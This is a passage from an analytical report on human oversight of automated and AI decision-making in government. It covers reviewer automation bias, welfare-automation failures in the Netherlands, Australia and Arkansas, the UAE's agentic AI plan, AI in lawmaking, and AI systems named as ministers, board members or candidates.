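In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that the serious loss is the ability to explain, challenge and revise decisions, not skills such as calculating with logarithm tables, which few people now need. An institution can lose this ability even as its output appears to improve. For example, a caseworker may send out clear, well-written refusals but be unable to tell an applicant why the rule behind them exists.

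### The cost of disagreeing and the blame for agreeing

A reviewer who rejects an output usually has to do some of the work that the software was supposed to save. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Many offices require a written justification to reject an output but only one click to approve it.

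A reviewer also needs information that the software may not give her. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who opens a finished decision has had no such preparation. The evidence that explanations from the software help is poor. Stein cites a large American study in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations added, the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

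A reviewer who fails to stop a bad decision is on record as having approved it. Green argues that oversight policies move responsibility from the leaders who chose and designed a system to relatively powerless frontline staff. A vendor can say that its product only advises, and an agency can say that an official made the final decision. These policies may also make a poor system easier to adopt, because the promise of a human check reassures the public.

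Blaming the last person involved can be misleading, as Stein's account of the American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 illustrates. Crews twice fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis identified unwarranted trust in those classifications as a main cause, but traced that trust to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews.

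Responsibility can nevertheless improve review. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following procedure helped less. Teams, however, were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows why an agency might stop paying for review even though it still catches errors:

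$$\text{uncaught errors} = N \times p \times (1-c)$$

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The agency then replaces its software with a much more accurate version, and the reviewers pay less attention because they now rarely see a mistake. N is the number of decisions, p is the machine's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

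| | Old software (p = 5%, c = 60%) | New software (p = 0.5%, c = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 5,000 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 3,000 | 50 |
| Errors that pass | 2,000 | 450 |
| Review time per error caught | 2.8 hours | 167 hours |

The public is better off with the new software because 1,550 fewer errors get through. But reviewers now catch one error in every 2,000 cases instead of one in every 33. This sixtyfold fall occurred because the software makes a tenth as many errors and reviewers catch a sixth as large a share of them. If they had stayed as alert as before, only 200 errors would have got through. Each error caught now takes about a month of someone's working time, so an accountant would probably recommend cutting the reviewers.

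It is uncertain how far the catch rate falls in practice, and the drop from 60% to 10% is an assumption chosen to illustrate the mechanism. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, notes that its tests of review did not examine this effect.

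The formula also treats errors as if they occurred one at a time. Suppose an update makes the new software misread one kind of income and wrongly reject 4,000 claims in a month. If the chance of this is one in 20 each year, it adds an average of only 200 errors a year before review, but in a year when it happened, it would cause eight times as many errors as the software normally makes. Much of the value of keeping reviewers may come from noticing such a failure early, which a calculation based on ordinary years leaves out.

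Reviewers who see one case at a time may not notice a pattern of errors. Sánchez makes this point about the sepsis tool discussed earlier, which hospitals used routinely without recognising how poorly it performed. A doctor who sees one alert after another cannot tell how accurate the tool is across thousands of patients. Someone has to compare results across cases and have the authority to stop the system.

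### The Dutch, Australian and Arkansas cases

Governments have already automated decisions about welfare and care, with disastrous results. Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, recount three cases in an opinion piece on the dangers of government by algorithm. The figures below for the number of people affected come from their piece.

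In the Netherlands, the tax administration used a machine-learning model, trained on past cases, to select childcare-benefit claims for closer checks. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the model treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. They say the system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud, and that the state took more than 2,000 children into care. People did much of the work after the model had selected the claims. Officials examined those claims without being able to see why the model had chosen them. The administration demanded whole years of benefit back over small mistakes, under a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019.

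Parents could object and appeal, but for years this rarely helped. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered more over the next few years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Most of the false accusations were made long before 2021, the date Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give, and compensation took years more.

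Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule that spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with what she had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The rule would credit her with A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported nothing, and she could be given a debt because of the difference. She then had to prove that she did not owe it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

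According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion between 2015 and 2019. People could appeal, and in 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government neither challenged the ruling in court nor stopped the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court and the government conceded that the debt at issue was unlawful. In 2023 a Royal Commission condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

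Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care. Under the system introduced that year, nurses still visited and asked questions, but software applied fixed rules to convert the answers into hours, and the nurses could not change the result. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia lost 20% to 50% of their care in Arkansas and in Idaho, which made a similar change. Legal-aid lawyers sued, and the litigation exposed mistakes in the software that the state had not found. In 2018, more than two years after the cuts began, a state court barred Arkansas from using the system because the state had not properly notified the public of the change.

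Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, so a government can lose control of its decisions, or take control away from its own staff, without it. Fixed rules can also be hard to understand. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that nobody, including its creators, could fully explain the Arkansas system.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The Arkansas nurses may have seen that a patient needed more care, but they had no power to grant it. In Australia, the tribunal caught the error, but the agency carried on. Both governments also had a financial reason not to look closely. In all three countries, it was mostly people outside the agency who corrected the errors, and this took years because they had to overcome the agency's resistance as well as find the fault.

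### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a much broader use of automation. The government intends to move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said that AI models could now carry out a series of actions without human intervention.

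Ministers and heads of agencies will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt the new system. This gives them little reason to pay for careful review, which already looks expensive by the arithmetic above. The government promised training for all federal employees, a phased introduction and continuous assessment of performance and impact. But it did not explain in its description of the project how someone refused a service could get a person to reconsider.

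Later statements put more emphasis on people. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's national committee, as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people". His own ministry and the Presidential Court have each set a higher target of 75%. The slogan at an August workshop for more than 100 officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

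The UAE wants agentic AI to power half of government operations, and how much control people would keep depends on what counts towards that half. A ministry could count both an agent that renews an undisputed licence and one that stops a widow's pension. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, calls the target achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many cases. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

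*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November, the UAE cabinet had approved a strategy for agentic AI, and 17 partners, including Microsoft and IBM, had joined a shared government platform for building agents. These are preparations, so it is too early to judge how well the agents decide or how often people correct them.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace. The record of the older systems supports their concern about scale but does not prove that today's AI agents would make the same mistakes, and some might make fewer than the staff they replace.

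The stronger reason for concern is that some of the checks that exposed the earlier mistakes are weaker in the UAE. Dutch, Australian and American victims eventually got help from independent courts, journalists, legislators or lawyers willing to sue the state. The UAE's national assembly is largely advisory, and its press has much less freedom to criticise the government. If an agent there wrongly refused thousands of claims, the government would depend more heavily on its own staff to discover the error and report it upwards, and those staff work under ministers who are judged on fast adoption.

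### Conditions under which review has worked

The best evidence that people and AI can check each other's work well comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the lower workload did not lead to more missed cancers, though the trial did not measure deaths.

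Sánchez suggests that this worked because the task was narrow and the software pointed to a specific spot that a radiologist could inspect quickly. A written diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor may have to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. Permit software could apply this by linking each claim in a draft to the supporting page of the application.

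A reviewer also does better if she has evidence that the software lacks. Green mentions one exception to his generally negative findings, an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there overrode many of the tool's errors. The score came from administrative records, but staff also had the caller's allegation, which gave them an independent reason to doubt the score. A reviewer who sees only the software's own summary has no such evidence to check it against.

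*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance. The reviewer then does the whole job, however, so the agency saves little time. An agency could still require this for a random sample of cases, which would keep reviewers in practice and provide a running estimate of how often the software is wrong.

Warnings about particular cases may take fewer resources. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again used six cases, with errors planted in three of the AI's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the chatbot had been on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other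 half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging but imprecise. The method also requires reviewers to trust additional AI models, and it depends on those models not sharing the first one's mistakes.

According to Stein's account of aviation, training works better when people experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them that it can fail. Bainbridge cautioned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She preferred regular practice, either running the real process by hand for a short time each shift or using a simulator. Reviewers in a benefits office could practice by deciding some claims from scratch every week.

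None of this would have helped the Arkansas nurses, who lacked the authority to act on what they saw. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to abandon the algorithm if the review does not work. Even a system that passes this test needs continued spending on the people who monitor it. Bainbridge thought the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training its operators.

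## AI in drafting, amending and passing laws

A parliament should be better than a benefits office at catching a machine's mistakes, because many people handle a bill, including opponents who want to find fault with it, and they usually have weeks to look. But legislators have never read every submission, clause and amendment themselves. Staff sort, summarise and draft for them, and AI now does some of this work.

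### What parliaments use AI for

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, regularly surveys the technology they use. In 2024, 29% of parliaments used AI for at least one purpose, but only 3% used it to draft bills and manage amendments, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's summary of a meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, reports preliminary data for 2026 that put the overall share at 88%. This share doesn't measure how much AI matters in a parliament's work, because it counts a parliament that only uses AI to transcribe debates the same as one whose staff draft bills with a chatbot.

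The officials agreed that rules were lagging behind the use of AI, much of which was informal and undeclared. Some members were buying AI tools out of their parliamentary allowances, without a contract between the supplier and the parliament. The IPU released the full survey, covering 118 chambers in 89 countries, in November 2026. According to Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, it recommends that parliaments adopt rules before they start using AI, including a policy on permitted uses and a person to review the output. Many parliaments have already started using AI without such rules.

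COSAC (2026), the conference of EU affairs committees from parliaments across the European Union, asked about specific uses of AI and received 36 responses, which covered the European Parliament and nearly every national chamber. The last column of the table is illustrative.

| Use of AI | Respondents | What an unnoticed error could change |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 | What members read and propose |
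| Research and finding information | 16 | The facts and laws that members rely on |
| Translation | 14 | What a text means in one language |
| Transcription | 11 | The record of what a member said |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 | Which problems in a bill members notice |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 | Whether members hear of a proposal in time |

The number for transcription is probably too low, because COSAC did not list it as an option and respondents had to mention it themselves.

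Transcription poses little risk to members' control of legislation because they can check the transcript against the recording. Search is also fairly safe as long as it leads them to the original document. Summaries are riskier because members can't tell whether a summary left out an inconvenient paragraph unless they read the original.

Of the 33 parliamentary respondents that answered COSAC's question about AI's risks, 26 named accuracy or reliability. Most also said that AI saved time in drafting or research, though this was their own impression. Only seven had trained members of parliament as well as staff.

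### Deciding what to propose

In June 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that his prompt was 49 words long and that the chatbot returned a complete draft, including a justification. The council passed the ordinance unanimously. Rosário did not reveal that he had used ChatGPT until a week after it became law, according to Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*

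Rosário chose the problem and the remedy, so the main policy was his. But an ordinance requires more decisions than his 49-word prompt could cover, such as how residents prove a theft, and the chatbot supplied the first answer on any point he left open. The other councillors could read and change the text, but they did not know that perhaps no one had thought about some of its details. Knowing this would have helped them decide which parts to check. The ordinance was short and seems harmless, so the case shows only that a legislature can pass an AI-written law without knowing that AI wrote it.

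Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, openly uses AI and wants it to help at every stage of lawmaking. Its AI-Quryltai platform is meant to identify public problems from citizens' appeals, statistics and court cases, to draft provisions, and later to evaluate how the law works. The first bill it has helped to write, on children's safety online, contains more than 120 amendments. In Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, the head of the parliament's AI laboratory says that AI "does not determine the substance of public policy". However, the bill's co-author says AI-Quryltai helped to develop the measures themselves, including parental controls on all platforms.

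Both statements could be true if the deputies seriously considered other measures. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that they reviewed and refined every AI-generated proposal with outside lawyers and security experts. Qazinform is the state news agency and the platform is still in a pilot phase, so there is no independent evidence of how thorough the review was. To notice a slant this early, a deputy would need to see which complaints the software ranked low and think of measures it did not suggest.

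### Summarising what the public thinks

When the British government reviewed the water industry in 2025, it received more than 50,000 submissions. Consult, a tool the government had built, sorted them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. These are the government's own figures, reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The government believes wider use of Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

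Twenty-two hours is 1,320 minutes. If the experts had spent one minute on each submission, they would have read about 2.6% of them. A random sample of that size is plenty for estimating how common a popular opinion is, but it is much less useful for finding a rare one. Suppose 50 of the submissions came from engineers who had spotted the same flaw in the plan. The sample would contain one or two of them on average, and the chance that it contained none would be

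$$\left(1-\frac{1{,}320}{50{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 26\%$$

Even if the experts read one of these submissions, they might not realise that it belonged to a group.

The software therefore strongly influences what counts as a theme. Officials used to decide this themselves, but people reading hundreds of letters also miss things, so Consult may well be more consistent than the officials it helps. To check its work, a legislator would need to know that the government had used AI, and would need the original submissions and a list of those that fitted no theme. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, told Stokel-Walker that disclosure is vital and that people still have to check the themes.

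AI also makes it easy to flood a public consultation with fake comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested this on a US federal consultation about Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the consultation received. When he asked people to tell his comments from real ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. GPT-2 was primitive by today's standards, and someone who wanted to influence the result would not have told the agency.

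Consultations collect arguments rather than votes, so a thousand copies of an argument should in principle count no more than one. But counting is tempting when a tool reports how many submissions support each theme. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests to Stokel-Walker that each citizen should be able to contribute only once. That would require identity checks, which could put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Schmitz also sees an opportunity to win back trust, because AI makes it easier for people to deal with government. A tenant who would never have written a formal objection can now produce one in ten minutes. Officials should want to hear from her even if AI wrote the text, so submissions from invented people are a bigger problem than AI-written ones from real people.

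### Writing the bill

In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. Staff and outside groups now send them drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Politico reporting summarised in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). An anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves. This is only one person's estimate, but it fits Sánchez's suggestion that written answers are hard to check.

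The office had little time to spare anyway. During the 2023–2024 Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Divided among its current 78 attorneys, that would be about 670 documents each over two years. The number of attorneys has grown by 59% since the 2019–2020 Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22%.

Small mistakes in a bill can matter a great deal. Suppose a member asks a chatbot to draft a law saying that an environment agency must refuse a discharge permit if the river already contains too much metal, and the chatbot writes that the agency "may" refuse it. The sentence reads well either way, so the member may not notice that the rule is now optional. If she had explained the idea to an experienced drafter, he would probably have asked which she meant, but if he receives a finished text, he may assume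 that she has already decided.

Officials who help individual members of the British House of Commons draft bills and amendments have access to Microsoft's Copilot. Nobody records whether they use it, according to a parliamentary answer by Smith (2026), in *Legislative Drafting*. Smith, answering for the commission that runs the House, added that members take responsibility for a text by presenting it. A member therefore has formal authority over her bill but may be unable to find out which parts a person wrote. A separate office drafts government bills, and Smith's answer did not cover it in detail.

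New Zealand's law-drafting office has tested AI for writing the explanatory notes that describe each clause of a bill. Stokel-Walker reports that the system produced only first drafts and that the office was concerned about over-reliance. These notes deserve careful checking because a busy legislator may read the note instead of the clause. If the note is wrong, she could vote for something she would have opposed.

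The UAE announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025, when its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, and to suggest changes to legislation. At the launch, the prime minister forecast that this could speed up law-making by as much as 70%.

The UAE's advisory assembly, the Federal National Council, has its own AI tools. WAM's *FNC Secretary-General highlights AI applications at World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels* (2026) reports that the secretary-general described using them for research and briefings, and acknowledged difficulties with specialised terminology and accuracy. If the cabinet's AI proposed a law and the council's AI briefed members on it, both systems could miss the same problems, especially if they ran on the same model. Members would need advice from someone who had not used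 either system.

### Sorting the amendments

Members can propose thousands of amendments to a bill, and the Italian Senate once received millions for a single bill from opponents who wanted to block it. The Senate's staff now use a system called GEM to analyse amendments and automate part of their processing. Both chambers of the French parliament also use AI to sort and classify amendments, according to COSAC. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a programme called Ulysses that analyses and classifies legislative material. Stokel-Walker reports that the chamber is adding an internal chatbot to Ulysses and making it easier for staff to use outside models such as Claude and Gemini.

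The order in which amendments are sorted for voting can determine the result. Suppose a bill allows two milligrams of nickel per litre of wastewater. One amendment would reduce this to one milligram and another to half a milligram, and adopting either removes the other from the agenda. If a majority prefers both amendments to the original text, and members vote on each as it comes up, whichever comes first will win. If software also groups similar amendments and treats one with a narrow exemption as a duplicate of one without it, the chamber may never vote on the exemption.

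Bar-Siman-Tov describes tests in which Bonomi, Lupo and Piccirilli used ChatGPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check amendments against formal and substantive requirements and put them in voting order. They concluded that AI could significantly help parliaments with this work if introduced cautiously. Both models are now outdated, so the tests are weak evidence of how well today's systems would do.

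Distortion is easier to notice here than in a consultation because each member knows her own amendment. If the parliament publishes the groups and voting order in advance, with reasons, she can check how hers was handled and object. Small parties with few staff will find this harder when there are thousands of amendments.

Officials at the European Parliament are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. Members can get such advice in seconds, so the lawyers could not keep up if this happened often. The Italian Senate told COSAC that people might also use AI to obstruct proceedings deliberately.

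Staff of the European Parliament have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members do not have to disclose it. In November 2026, the parliament was preparing guidelines for members on being open about their use of AI and checking its output. Stanciuc reports that making the guidelines binding might require a change to the parliament's rules of procedure. Disclosure would help the lawyers decide which citations to check first, though it would not show which amendments were wrong.

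### Debate and the vote

Journalists for The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* ran British parliamentary debates through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They estimated that AI had drafted a tenth of the words spoken, up from almost none in 2024. Researchers at a British and a Swedish university found signs of AI in 243 of 4,200 speeches, or about 6%, according to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* The two estimates are not directly comparable because they measure shares of words and of speeches respectively, and used different detection methods.

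The AI detector Pangram flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing as AI. But no detector can distinguish a member who worked out her argument and asked a chatbot to polish it from one who read out an argument she had never considered. Sarah Hall, a Labour MP who uses AI heavily, told The Economist that it is an assistant and that the time it saves goes to her constituents. British procedure allows members to interrupt a speaker with a question and find out how well she understands her argument, but they cannot do this with a written submission.

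AI text also appears in the proposals that members debate. LBC reports that the researchers found signs of it in nearly 10% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–2026 session. Another analysis, cited by The Economist, found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway, though a single AI-written sentence might be enough for a proposal to count.

Legislators still cast the votes. Bar-Siman-Tov writes that no jurisdiction is seriously considering replacing them all with AI, although there have been experiments with AI ministers and candidates, which the next section covers. At this stage, AI influences legislators mainly through the briefings they read before voting. A briefing can be entirely accurate and still omit the clause that matters most to a legislator's voters. The legislator would need to see the bill marked up against existing law, or talk to an opponent who had read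 it, to notice the omission.

### Regulations that legislators do not vote on

Legislatures leave much of the detail of the law to government agencies, which write binding regulations. According to ProPublica reporting cited by Stokel-Walker, a US Department of Transportation lawyer said the federal government planned to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting text to support new rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and hoped to eliminate half of them.

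Deleting a rule can take as much judgement as writing one, because somebody has to know why it exists and whether a statute requires it. Elected legislatures don't usually vote on these deletions, so the courts are the main external check. American agencies must give reasons for their decisions. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not follow the required procedures. But a court can't act until someone sues, and a fluent AI-written justification may hide that no official weighed the arguments.

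### Laws that people cannot follow without AI

Kulveit and colleagues fear that laws could become too complex for citizens to deal with without AI. One reply is that legislators have always relied on professional drafters, and very few could explain every cross-reference in the bills they pass. They keep control because they set the aims, ask questions and cast the votes, so that control would change little if AI were just another drafter.

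AI may be better than people at finding errors in legislation. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in a gambling law. The mistake had let online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax a month, according to Stokel-Walker, and the prime minister has since suggested that parliament use AI to check bills. Legal scholars Araszkiewicz and Florczak-Wątor, as summarised by Bar-Siman-Tov, believe AI could remove so many contradictions and ambiguities that they call its use in drafting a constitutional imperative. However, Bar-Siman-Tov noted in 2025 that language models still performed worse than expert drafters.

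Comparing AI to human drafters is useful but incomplete. A human drafter can tell a member why he chose "must", and will probably remember the conversation that led to it. The limited number of drafters has also helped restrict how much law a parliament can produce. If a government can generate a 2,000-page bill in a day, the opposition will need AI to read it, and so will the businesses and citizens who have to obey it. This has not happened yet. The evidence so far is of mistakes and extra work for lawyers. It does not show that AI has made statutes longer or harder to understand.

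Legislators who keep the vote have effective control only if they can reject a text and get a different one. For now, most national parliaments can, because they have staff who can write a bill without AI. One parliament represented at the IPU meeting had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice after a supplier switched off the model it was using. Losing a model is a nuisance when staff can do the work without AI, but it would be much more serious if they no longer knew how.

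Officials at the meeting were concerned that AI is taking over the tasks from which junior staff used to learn parliamentary procedure. A parliament could have trainees write some bills without AI, but an office like the House's, with hundreds of documents per lawyer, does not have time for this.

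## AI systems as office-holders, candidates and voters

A legislator who uses AI to draft a bill still casts the vote herself. In 2025, Albania went further by naming an AI system a minister, and Kazakhstan named another a voting member of a board. Neither system seems to have taken much power from people so far, but both make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision.

### Albania's virtual minister

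Diella began in 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a member of his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

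Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers, which rules out software. The president's decree on the new cabinet avoided this restriction by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. If Diella awarded a road contract unlawfully, Rama would therefore have to answer for it. The state's information-technology agency, AKSHI, built the system with help from Microsoft.

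It matters a great deal who configures such a system, because software can apply corrupt criteria exactly as written. An official might write a tender that requires bidders to own an asphalt plant within 20 kilometres of the road, knowing that only his cousin owns one. An evaluator that never takes bribes would still choose the cousin. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of manipulating tenders. A month later, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which is a journalist's accusation and not a court's finding.

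Diella's actual role in procurement has grown slowly. In an undated Albanian government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into tenders was the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that she said its use would begin that autumn. This was more than a year after Rama had promised that Diella would award every contract.

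By mid-November the government was using a video message from Diella to present a new model of centralised purchasing, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the first statements about Diella, anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it manually. This would give losing bidders some effective control, as long as they can finish checking before the winning bidder starts work.

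### Kazakhstan's digital director

In September 2025, an AI system called SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in the country's largest oil, rail and energy companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses documents including internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

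SKAI does not seem to be independent. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its board, which the prime minister chairs. The country's AI ministry owns the underlying model, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). The fund seems to have stopped calling SKAI independent, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as a member but not as one of the four independent directors.

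The fund's annual report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held in 2025 after its election. The fund's head of digitalisation told reporters that SKAI produced an opinion on each item and voted "for" on almost all of them, as the other members did. If all seven human members vote, SKAI's vote can at most turn a four-to-three result into a tie, so it has probably not decided anything yet. Its opinions could influence decisions more than its vote does if the directors come to rely on them.

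SKAI might not legally be a director. In January 2026, TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator to an association of minority shareholders. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can sit on a company's board, even if the state owns the company, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. A shareholder who lost money through a careless decision could sue a human director, but SKAI has no money to pay damages and no career to protect.

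The fund kept SKAI on the board anyway. The Kazakh stock exchange (KASE) reported in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (May 2026) that the board consisted of "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted as a person.

Interfax's *В Астане задержаны главы госфонда "Самрук-Казына" и КТЖ* (2026) reports that on 11 November the security service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap", on suspicion of corruption. The government named a successor on 1 December, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The suspicion is unproven, and neither account connects SKAI with the case. But human investigators brought the case, although the fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its management more transparent.

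### The UAE's cabinet adviser

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. The system was to analyse decisions as ministers took them and offer technical advice. It was given no vote, so ministers still make the decisions and remain responsible for them.

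This adviser could still become more powerful than SKAI, whose one vote affects one fund. If the same system advises every federal board, whoever chooses its data and instructions can influence all the boards at once, and the boards would all share its mistakes.

### Candidates who promise to obey software

AI candidates have so far been people who promise to do what a system tells them. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". A chatbot from a company he chaired talked to voters and collected their ideas for volunteers to score. Endacott said he would vote in parliament for whatever the volunteers approved. He received 179 votes and came last. If he had won, he would have been the member of parliament and legally free to ignore both the chatbot and the volunteers.

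In Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, a campaign presented an AI avatar called Gaitana as a candidate for seats reserved for Indigenous communities. Colombia's constitution requires a senator to be a citizen by birth, so the legal candidates had to be people.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make all his decisions. The chatbot used an OpenAI model, and during the campaign OpenAI cut off his access for breaking its rules on political campaigning. He moved the chatbot elsewhere and lost the election. If he had been in office at the time, a private company would have cut off the system making the mayor's decisions without consulting any voters.

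A voter who supports such a candidate has to trust the politician to keep a promise that no court will enforce, and also trust whoever maintains the model. She can vote him out if he breaks his word, but it would be harder to judge whether he had kept it if an update changed the model's positions halfway through his term.

### Delegates that vote as a citizen would

Some researchers would rather give AI software to voters than to politicians. In 2018, César Hidalgo, who studies collective decision-making, proposed replacing elected representatives with software agents, one for each citizen, that would vote on bills as that citizen would. No national election accepts votes cast by such agents.

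A delegate of this kind learns from a record about its owner, such as her answers to a questionnaire, her past choices and perhaps her age and education. Developers can train a language model on many people's records or include hers in the model's instructions. The model then predicts which option a person with her record would choose on a new proposal. Researchers test its accuracy by hiding some of the choices people have already made and counting how many the model predicts correctly.

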